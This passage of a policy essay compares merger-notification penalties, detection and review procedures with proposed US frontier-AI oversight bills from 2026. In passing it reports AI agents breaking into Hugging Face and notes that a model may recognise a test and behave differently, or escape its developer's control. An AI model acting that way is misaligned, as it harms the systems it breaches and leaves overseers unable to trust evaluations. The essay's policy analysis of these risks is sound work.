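chance of detection × fine > gain from not complying

If a company gains $10 million by breaking the rule and expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $100 million to deter it. This assumes that the company calculates the odds and cares only about money, which is reasonable for a company that takes legal advice on whether to close the deal early but fits poorly for one that forgot to file.

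The original HSR penalty of $10,000 a day would have failed this test in the case that inspired the Act. By Representative Rodino's account, El Paso's illegal merger earned it $24,000 a day, so the company would have come out $14,000 a day ahead even if it had been certain to be caught.

Illumina's decision is a better test because the Commission described the company's reasoning when it fined it. According to the Commission, Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the high break-up fee it would owe if the purchase fell through. It had also considered the profits it could make even if it had to sell Grail. No court examined these findings, because the Commission withdrew the fine after losing on jurisdiction.

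Detection was certain because the Commission was already investigating, and the fine was close to the legal maximum of 10% of turnover. But the fine of €432 million (about $480 million) was less than 7% of the $7.1 billion Illumina was paying for Grail. Illumina was also arguing in court that the Commission had no power over the deal. If Illumina gave itself a 40% chance of winning that argument, the expected fine was 0.6 × $480 million, or $288 million. Closing would then make sense if holding on to Grail was worth more than $288 million to Illumina, about 4% of the purchase price.

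A fine ceiling based on the buyer's turnover was too low here because Illumina paid well over a year of its own revenue for Grail. The same could happen with AI, where a developer may spend several times its annual revenue betting that a new model will put it ahead.

### Unwinding, deletion and extra notice

Illumina never had to pay the fine, but it lost billions of dollars on Grail. The threat of having to give up Grail did not stop it from closing the deal either, probably because it expected to win.

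Authorities have several sanctions besides fines. The Commission can order companies to dissolve a merger they carried out too early, and can revoke a clearance that rested on incorrect information. An American court can grant whatever "equitable relief" it thinks necessary, and the Justice Department originally asked for structural changes at KKR as well as money. The FTC can require a company to report deals it would not normally have to file, as it did with Edwards.

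If a developer released a hosted model without giving notice, the authority could make it withdraw the model, notify and then serve the whole waiting period. If the model brings in an extra $250 million a month, a 30-day suspension costs the developer about that much, plus whatever it loses when customers switch to a rival. Unlike a daily fine, this sanction grows with the value of the model. It also hurts businesses that built on the model in good faith, so the authority might let existing customers keep using it while the developer stopped taking new ones. A suspension would achieve nothing for models whose weights have been published.

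Deleting a model is the closest equivalent to unwinding a merger. In a 2021 privacy case, the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would be a far harsher punishment, and would be hard to justify if the developer's only offence was filing late. Deletion makes more sense when a developer hid a model and tests later show that it is dangerous.

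An extended duty to notify would probably be the most useful of these sanctions. The authority could require a developer caught hiding one model to report every later training run for five years, whatever its compute. This would be a small burden for an honest company, and the authority would no longer depend on the developer's judgement about which models are over the threshold.

### A developer that notifies 60 days late

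The maximum fine depends heavily on the formula. If a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover notified an authority of a powerful model 60 days late, the fine at the HSR rate would be at most 60 × $53,088, or about $3.2 million. The EU AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover would allow $600 million, and the 10% ceiling in EU merger law would allow $2 billion. The caps in the California and New York laws are lower than the HSR figure, though those laws require different reports.

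The last column assumes that the developer gains $100 million by skipping the notice, for instance by releasing a profitable model a few weeks before a waiting period would end.

| Formula | Maximum fine | Time in which the developer earns that much | Chance of detection needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes | Even certain detection is not enough |
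| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes | Even certain detection is not enough |
| HSR daily rate for 60 days | $3.2 million | 84 minutes | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 11 days | 17% |
| EU Merger Regulation, 10% of turnover | $2 billion | 37 days | 5% |

California's attorney general would have to establish 100 separate violations to reach $100 million in fines. The capped state fines may still influence a company that cares about its reputation or its relations with the state government, but they are negligible as a financial deterrent to a developer of this size.

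The two European rows are the most favourable case because they assume that the authority imposes the maximum fine. General Electric's fine was about a twentieth of the maximum. If the Commission fined the late developer at the same rate under the AI Act, the fine would be about $30 million, which would not deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million, even if detection were certain. But the AI Act currently has no waiting period, so a developer gains much less by hiding a model from the Commission. If it saves $10 million in testing and legal work, a $30 million fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection is above one in three.

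Turnover is a bad basis for fining young companies. A well-funded laboratory that has spent $5 billion on chips but sold nothing yet would face a fine of at most €15 million under the AI Act. Lawmakers could base the ceiling on the developer's turnover or its annual spending on AI, whichever is higher.

They could also combine the two formulas. A fine of 0.05% of annual turnover for each day of delay would cost the $20 billion developer $10 million a day and reach the AI Act's 3% ceiling after 60 days. A developer with $1 billion in turnover would pay $500,000 a day. Each could calculate its fine in advance and would save money by coming forward a day sooner, until the fine reached the ceiling. After that, a company that had hidden a model for a year would need some other reason to report it.

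### How anyone would find an unreported model

These fines matter only if someone discovers the violation. Many mergers become public without any filing, but even then an authority usually needs a lead. In the cases above, the leads came from the press (Altice), a third party (General Electric), the company's own later announcement (Facebook), and a suspiciously thin filing (KKR).

A developer that releases a model makes the model's existence public, though not its training compute. The authority can test a released model, compare it with others and ask questions if it performs like a model over the threshold. A model that stays inside the company leaves far less evidence, and the authority would probably learn of it only if someone with inside knowledge reported it.

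The law could require cloud providers to report any customer that rented enough chips for long enough to pass the threshold, even if the provider can't tell what the customer did with them. This would work well for start-ups but badly for the largest developers, which often run their own data centres or depend on a cloud company that has invested in them and shares their interest in a quick release.

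Staff know more. A large training run involves many people, and the chance that one of them talks adds up quickly. If 200 employees each had a 0.5% chance of reporting a hidden model, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.995^200 = 63%

The real figure could be much lower. Employees influence one another, own shares in the company and may fear for their careers. Most also won't know whether the legal department sent a notification. The EU's public list of systemic-risk models should help, because an engineer can check whether a released model is on it. An authority could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases above $1 million. At 10%, a whistleblower would receive $60 million from a $600 million fine, enough to make up for a lost career, but only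 $100,000 from California's maximum fine for one violation.

Incident investigations are the other likely way to discover unreported models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the investigators had to find out which models had taken part. A similar inquiry could turn up an unreported model, but only after the harm had happened, and only if the model had caused visible trouble. Even so, a developer considering hiding a model has to allow for the possibility that it will misbehave and that the missing notification will then add to the consequences.

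Each additional source of detection raises the chance of being caught. If cloud records had a 20% chance of revealing a violation, staff 30% and an incident 10%, all independent, the combined chance would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9), or about 50%. The AI Act's maximum fine would then deter a gain of up to $300 million, compared with $180 million if staff reports were the only source. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for AI, so the figures only illustrate how much a second or third source could add. Unlike raising the fine, improving detection does not make the penalty harsher for a developer that made an honest mistake.

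### Proportionality and candour

The deterrence condition can justify almost any fine if the chance of detection is low enough. At a 1% chance, a $100 million gain would call for a $10 billion fine. A court would probably reject that, and it would be unfair to the few companies that get caught. KKR's main constitutional argument was similar, that the penalty had no connection with any harm its filings had caused. The reply is that a notification fine punishes the loss of a chance to review, which is serious even if the deal turns out to be harmless. But this reply is stronger for a hidden deal than for a filing with one report missing. The HSR Act sets the same daily maximum for both, so the agencies have to distinguish between them when they decide how large a fine to seek.

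Heavy fines can also make companies less candid. Suppose a developer discovers in June that its compute estimate was wrong and that it should have notified a model in March. If it expects a 10% chance of detection and a $600 million fine, staying silent costs it $60 million on average. It will come forward only if the fine for doing so is well below $60 million. The authority can be lenient with companies that report themselves, because the fine is set high to make up for violations that go undetected, and it doesn't have to detect the ones that companies report.

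The American agencies already work roughly this way. They usually don't seek a penalty for a first missed filing if it was inadvertent and the company corrects it promptly. Berkshire Hathaway avoided a penalty this way in 2013. It then missed another filing within months, and in 2014 it paid $896,000, the maximum of $16,000 a day for 56 days.

The effect on internal documents is harder to manage. After the KKR settlement, Cooley advised clients that the best approach is "not creating 'hot' documents in the first instance", and suggested that antitrust lawyers review drafts before they circulate widely. This advice is sensible and proper, but if AI developers followed it, a safety researcher who suspected that a new model could deceive its users might have to clear the memo with a lawyer first, or might not write it at all. The authority would lose its best evidence, and the company's managers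 might never hear the warning. White & Case told clients to be over-inclusive when they collect documents for a filing, which creates the opposite problem by giving the authority too much to read.

Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot files the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate acts or crimes. An AI law could similarly provide that a frank risk assessment will not by itself lead to a fine, and that a developer which corrects an honest error within a fixed number of days will pay little or nothing. It could reserve its highest fines for developers that hide a model or alter the documents they submit, since a developer that deletes a paragraph on a model's dangers before filing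 is unlikely to have misunderstood the rule.

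## What the regulator does with a filing

Fines can persuade companies to file, but a filing only helps if somebody can judge it in time to act. American merger staff manage this by quickly setting most filings aside. Companies reported 2,031 deals in fiscal 2024, and the agencies challenged 34 of them, or 1.7%, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre in Oregon that wants lighter filing rules.

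Few deals draw even a second request. ICLE puts the average at 2.7% of reported deals between 2004 and 2024, which would mean about 55 of the 2,031. The FTC estimates that 8% need some further investigation, which would mean about 160. These are general rates applied to a single year, so the actual numbers for 2024 may differ. The agencies count a deal as "challenged" if they sued to block it, or if the companies changed or dropped it after hearing objections.

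ICLE takes the low rates as a reason to ask less of filers. But companies know that the agencies will see any large deal, and their lawyers probably talk them out of the worst ones before anybody files. The statistics can't measure how often that happens.

The agencies can sort filings quickly because most deals are easy to assess. If a pension fund buys a chain of car washes and owns no others, an official can see almost at once that the deal eliminates no competitor. An AI authority would have few easy cases, because every model over a well-placed threshold would be among the most capable of its time. Nearly every filing might need the close review that merger staff reserve for about one deal in 37.

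### The legal test for a merger

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Under the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission must prohibit a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition", particularly by creating or strengthening a dominant position. Both tests require predicting a merger's effects. Their wording is imprecise, but courts and authorities have spent decades interpreting it, and economists have supplied numbers to start from.

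The best known is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares of all the firms in a market. With four firms at 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, the index is:

40² + 25² + 20² + 15² = 2,850

If the second and third firms merge, their combined share is 45% and the index rises to 3,850. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800, so they would presume that this merger is harmful. The companies could still argue, for instance, that new rivals can easily enter the market.

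ICLE prefers a measure of the merged firm's incentive to raise prices. Suppose one company raises its price and 20% of the customers it loses go to its merger partner, which earns a 40% margin on each sale. If the two products sell for about the same price, the measure is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. ICLE wants the agencies to leave mergers below 5% alone. Economists disagree about which measure works better, but they can calculate both from ordinary sales data.

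### Who can stop a merger

Unlike the European Commission, which can prohibit a merger itself, the American agencies generally have to persuade a judge, and they sometimes fail.

In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop GTCR, a private equity firm, from buying Surmodics for $627 million. Surmodics was the largest American supplier of outsourced hydrophilic coatings, which make medical devices slippery, and GTCR already held a majority stake in the second largest. The companies offered to sell part of the business only in late July, weeks after the deadline for gathering evidence. According to A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster*, the FTC asked the court to disregard the offer because it had come too late to vet properly, but the court refused and denied the injunction because it decided that the sale would reduce the harm enough.

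The agencies are now considering whether a late offer of this kind should require a new filing. An AI authority would have to answer the same question, because a developer could add a new safeguard in the last week of a review. The authority would then have spent the waiting period testing a version the developer no longer planned to release.

### The dispute over a longer form

The HSR form changed little between the late 1970s and 2025. In late 2024 the FTC, including its current Republican chair, voted 5–0 for a much longer one. The new form took effect on 10 February 2025, and the FTC estimated that it raised the average time to prepare a filing from 37 hours to 105.

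Companies had to explain their strategic reasons for the deal, describe any supply relationships between them, and list officers and directors who also held positions at competitors. They also had to hand over some ordinary business reports about competition, even ones not written for the deal. The FTC argued that its staff needed this information to screen deals "efficiently and effectively". Without it, staff had to gather basic facts during the 30-day wait.

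A federal court in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026. The HSR Act lets the agencies demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a deal, and the court held that the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs. According to A&O Shearman, the two main reasons were that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented, and that the form imposed costs on all filers, including the 92% whose deals needed no further investigation.

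The first reason sets a demanding standard for the FTC, because officials who wrongly clear a merger for lack of a document may never discover the mistake. But economists study prices after mergers, so the FTC could have looked for cases that went wrong and checked what the old form had missed.

The second reason is stronger. If both parties file in each of 2,031 deals, an extra 68 hours per form adds up to about 276,000 hours a year, or roughly 8,100 hours for every deal the agencies challenge. ICLE adds that the cost of filing may prevent small, harmless deals. Nobody can count those deals either, so both sides of the debate rely partly on mergers that never took place.

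ICLE would have the agencies send extra questions only to companies whose filings raise concerns, as they did before 2025. It would keep electronic filing, the questions Congress ordered about foreign subsidies, and the list of officers with ties to competitors. A&O Shearman thinks the agencies may drop that list because it has little to do with whether the deal itself is harmful.

Companies have gone back to the old form. On 19 March an appeals court refused to reinstate the new one during the appeal, and later that month the agencies asked for public comment on a replacement. They also asked whether companies should have to report deals like Nvidia's with Groq. The appeal is now on hold, and the FTC has until January 2027 to decide whether to continue it. The FTC told the court it expected to propose new rules by the end of 2026. A&O Shearman does not expect a new form to be in use before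 early to mid 2028.

An AI authority would find it easier to justify a long form. If developers filed 40 models a year and spent 1,000 hours on each filing, the total would be 40,000 hours, about a seventh of the hours that the new HSR form added. A much larger share of those filings would also deserve a close look. But developers could still sue over any question that the authority added without evidence that it helped. Congress could prevent much of that litigation by listing the main contents of the filing in the statute, since even ICLE accepts the questions that Congress required.

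### What an AI filing would have to show

A useful filing would include the compute calculation, the results of dangerous-capability tests, the planned safeguards, the security around the weights, and a list of who would get access and when. The test results would have to come with the method, because a low score means little if the model had no tools and only an hour to work. Internal risk assessments would be as valuable as the Item 4 documents in the KKR case, for the same reason. The developer could also give the authority access to the model, which is better evidence than any description.

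The test the authority should apply is much less clear. AI law has no settled equivalent of merger law's "substantially lessen competition". The most developed American attempt is in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill from 2026. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

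Weighing benefits against risks makes sense in principle, but nobody knows how to measure the probabilities it requires. Suppose a model would bring $3 billion in benefits in its first year, and the worst plausible incident would cost $100 billion. If the chance of that incident is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected harm is $5 billion and the model fails. Two careful evaluators could look at the same month of tests and disagree by that much. Merger experts also disagree, but they can base their arguments on past prices and sales.

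Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes asking instead whether a model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" after accounting for the safeguards in use. This test is easier to apply because it leaves out the benefits, but somebody still has to decide what "significant" means.

Capability tests can settle only part of this. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test is capable of it, but a model that fails may have been prompted badly, tested too briefly, or have recognised the test and behaved differently. Success doesn't prove that a model is dangerous in practice either, because one that answers expert questions about viruses may still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. An authority should therefore investigate when a test shows a dangerous capability, and be slow to treat a failure to show one as proof of safety.

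### Who would do the testing

The federal government's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary set it up, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out, so a later secretary could close it. A draft bill that circulated in June 2026 would have established CAISI in statute and given it its own funding, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

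CAISI can do serious evaluation work. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. But those models were already public, and a pre-release review would have to meet a deadline. Official figures for CAISI's staff, its budget or the number of models it could test at once are hard to find, which is a problem for anyone proposing to give it a queue of filings.

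Suppose 40 models arrive each year and each takes six people the full 21 working days of a 30-day wait. The centre would need 5,040 working days of testing a year, or roughly 23 full-time testers. However, developers often release models within weeks of a rival. If eight filings arrived in the same month, the centre would need 48 testers, and with only 23 it would have to review some models much less thoroughly.

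Private evaluators could do some of the work. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist", and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Otherwise developers could choose the most lenient evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license evaluators. An evaluator that approved a model with inadequate safeguards would lose its licence, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill would also shield licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits. That should attract more evaluators, but it leaves the risk of losing the licence as their main reason to be careful.

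### Four ways to decide

Under the weakest rule, the developer gives notice and carries on, as it does under the EU AI Act. Similarly, Washington and Colorado now require merging companies to send their HSR forms to the state attorney general, and California will from 2027. A&O Shearman notes that the Washington and Colorado laws impose no waiting period of their own. The states don't need one because the federal waiting period already delays the deal, but AI developers face no other waiting period.

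A second option is the HSR rule, under which the developer waits for a fixed period and may then release the model unless the government acts. Developers know the earliest date they can release. But if the authority is too busy to review a model, the developer can release it without a review.

Certification reverses that default. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design, so the aircraft stays on the ground if the agency does nothing. The manufacturer must prove that the design meets detailed written standards, which can take five to nine years for an entirely new type. That wait is tolerable for an airliner that will fly for decades, but an AI model might be obsolete long before the process ended, and nobody has written comparable standards for AI models. Certification can also fail, as it did when the agency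 approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, killing 346 people.

The nearest American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face daily fines. The bill would make testing compulsory but would not quite require a certificate, because a developer could comply with the programme without passing a test.

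The last option lets developers release their models unless a judge finds a grave risk. The government has to discover the danger, gather evidence and win in court, possibly while people are already using the model. This gives developers the best protection against a careless or hostile government. It is also roughly how the United States policed mergers before 1976.

The choice between the HSR rule and certification matters most when the authority has too few staff. Suppose developers file 40 models, two of them dangerous, and the authority can test only 20, chosen at random, before the waiting period ends. Assume its tests always work. Under the HSR rule, the 20 untested models are released on time, and on average one of them is dangerous. Certification would keep that model off the market, along with 19 harmless ones. Hiring more testers reduces both kinds of error, so staffing is at least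 as important as the choice of rule.

### How the government stopped a model in June 2026

The US government has already blocked a frontier model without using any of these rules. The executive order of 2 June 2026 had ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the administration put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which critics called a licence by another name, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

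The order required US approval before foreign nationals could use the two models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of laws written to govern transfers of sensitive technology. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says the order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Fable entirely. Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for nearly three weeks.

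The Institute leaves open whether the decision was wise, which depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. It mainly argues that Congress should write a proper procedure, which seems right either way. A government that believes a model is dangerous will look for some power to stop it, and export law has no published test for dangerous models and no timetable designed for reviewing them. Both bills described below would close off that route, at least for catastrophic risks.

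### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among the six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill contains two duties that look like merger notification. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration with the Commerce Department. The registration covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, but not its models. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, the same amount Congress set in the HSR Act in 1976, when $10,000 was worth much more.

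Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. A developer could post the report and release the model in the same minute. The penalty for a missing report could reach $1 million a day, so the developer in the last section that notified 60 days late would risk $60 million. Large developers would send the department a summary of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months, which might give officials their earliest warning.

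The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report at least every six months, or within a week if a new capability made its earlier conclusions wrong. None of these reports would have to come before a release.

The bill's main power is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as a present or impending catastrophic risk, so on a literal reading a present risk would be enough even if the disaster itself were not close.

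The timetable is tight. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March, and its evaluator finds an imminent risk on 20 March. The evaluator must tell the Secretary by 23 March. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 25 March, the developer has until 4 April to ask for a hearing and would get a decision by 4 May. The provisional order lapses on 9 May unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on 4 May would last until 2 August, and the Secretary could renew it with fresh findings. The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

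In this example, the public has the model for 24 days before the order. The order would come too late if the developer had published the weights. The Secretary could act before release if officials already knew enough. The bill doesn't guarantee that they would, because the report on the model may arrive only on release day.

Supporters emphasise uniform rules. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, says the bill would replace a "fifty-state patchwork". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte saying that regulation has to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". The bill would make rules uniform by stopping states from imposing their own requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports on frontier risks. That would probably displace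 much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The bill has critics on both sides. Some in the industry complained that the audits in the June draft would endanger trade secrets, the Washington Examiner reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government would receive a lot of information under the bill but could act only on large events. For example, a developer would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed, but the Secretary could suspend the model only after finding a catastrophic risk. The bill has no equivalent of a second request that would hold a model back while officials investigate a suspicion.

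### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. It contains no waiting period. Developers would publish a report when releasing a substantially more capable model, assess their overall risks every six months, and have an independent evaluator review that assessment.

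The proposal offers several options for how the government could stop a dangerous model but doesn't choose among them. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, so that it could act only if required reports were missing, the evaluation was inadequate, or the developer's or evaluator's own assessment had found a significant risk. The equivalent in merger control would be to let the FTC challenge a deal only when the companies or their consultants had concluded that it was harmful. This restriction would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would give the government's own testers little influence.

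In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the main terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

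These thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the order of events differs. Under FRONTIER the Secretary stops the model and a court reviews the decision later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until a judge agrees to halt it. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, having lost access to its own best models in June without a court ruling. It also objected to giving the department a continuing power to halt models during talks over a separate Senate bill, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a report by Punchbowl. The concern about abuse of such a power is reasonable. But because a judge would need time to absorb technical evidence, the draft would be stronger if it let the department impose a short pause while the court decided, which Anthropic's own framework lists as an option.

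Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill on 5 November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It would override some state laws, but in June Anthropic said that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Anthropic's position is therefore consistent only if this draft is strong enough.

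### The Senate draft

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating a third approach. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

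That would resemble the Commission's power over mergers, since the government would decide first and the company would sue afterwards. But without a text, nobody can say whether developers would have to notify the government early enough for it to use the power before release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate on 16 September for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. They also want states to stay free to go further, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would fully allow.

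| Proposal | Notice of a new model | Must the developer wait? | Ground for stopping a model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submission for testing before release | Yes, until it complies with the testing programme | Failure to comply | Energy Department runs the programme |
| FRONTIER Act | Public report before or at release | No | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders |
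| Anthropic's framework | Public report at release | No | Missing or inadequate reports, or an assessment that finds significant catastrophic risk | An agency, or a court at its request |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Public report on new models | None reported | Foreseeable, imminent risk above set levels of harm | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Senate draft | Not yet public | Not yet public | Government judges the model unsafe | Government, with a right to challenge in court |

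None of the 2026 proposals with known terms copies the HSR waiting period. They focus on what the government may do once it has found a serious danger, and give it little protected time before release to look for one. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the Senate bill within a week. By mid-October, Congress had not passed a federal AI law and had left Washington until after the midterm elections. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.
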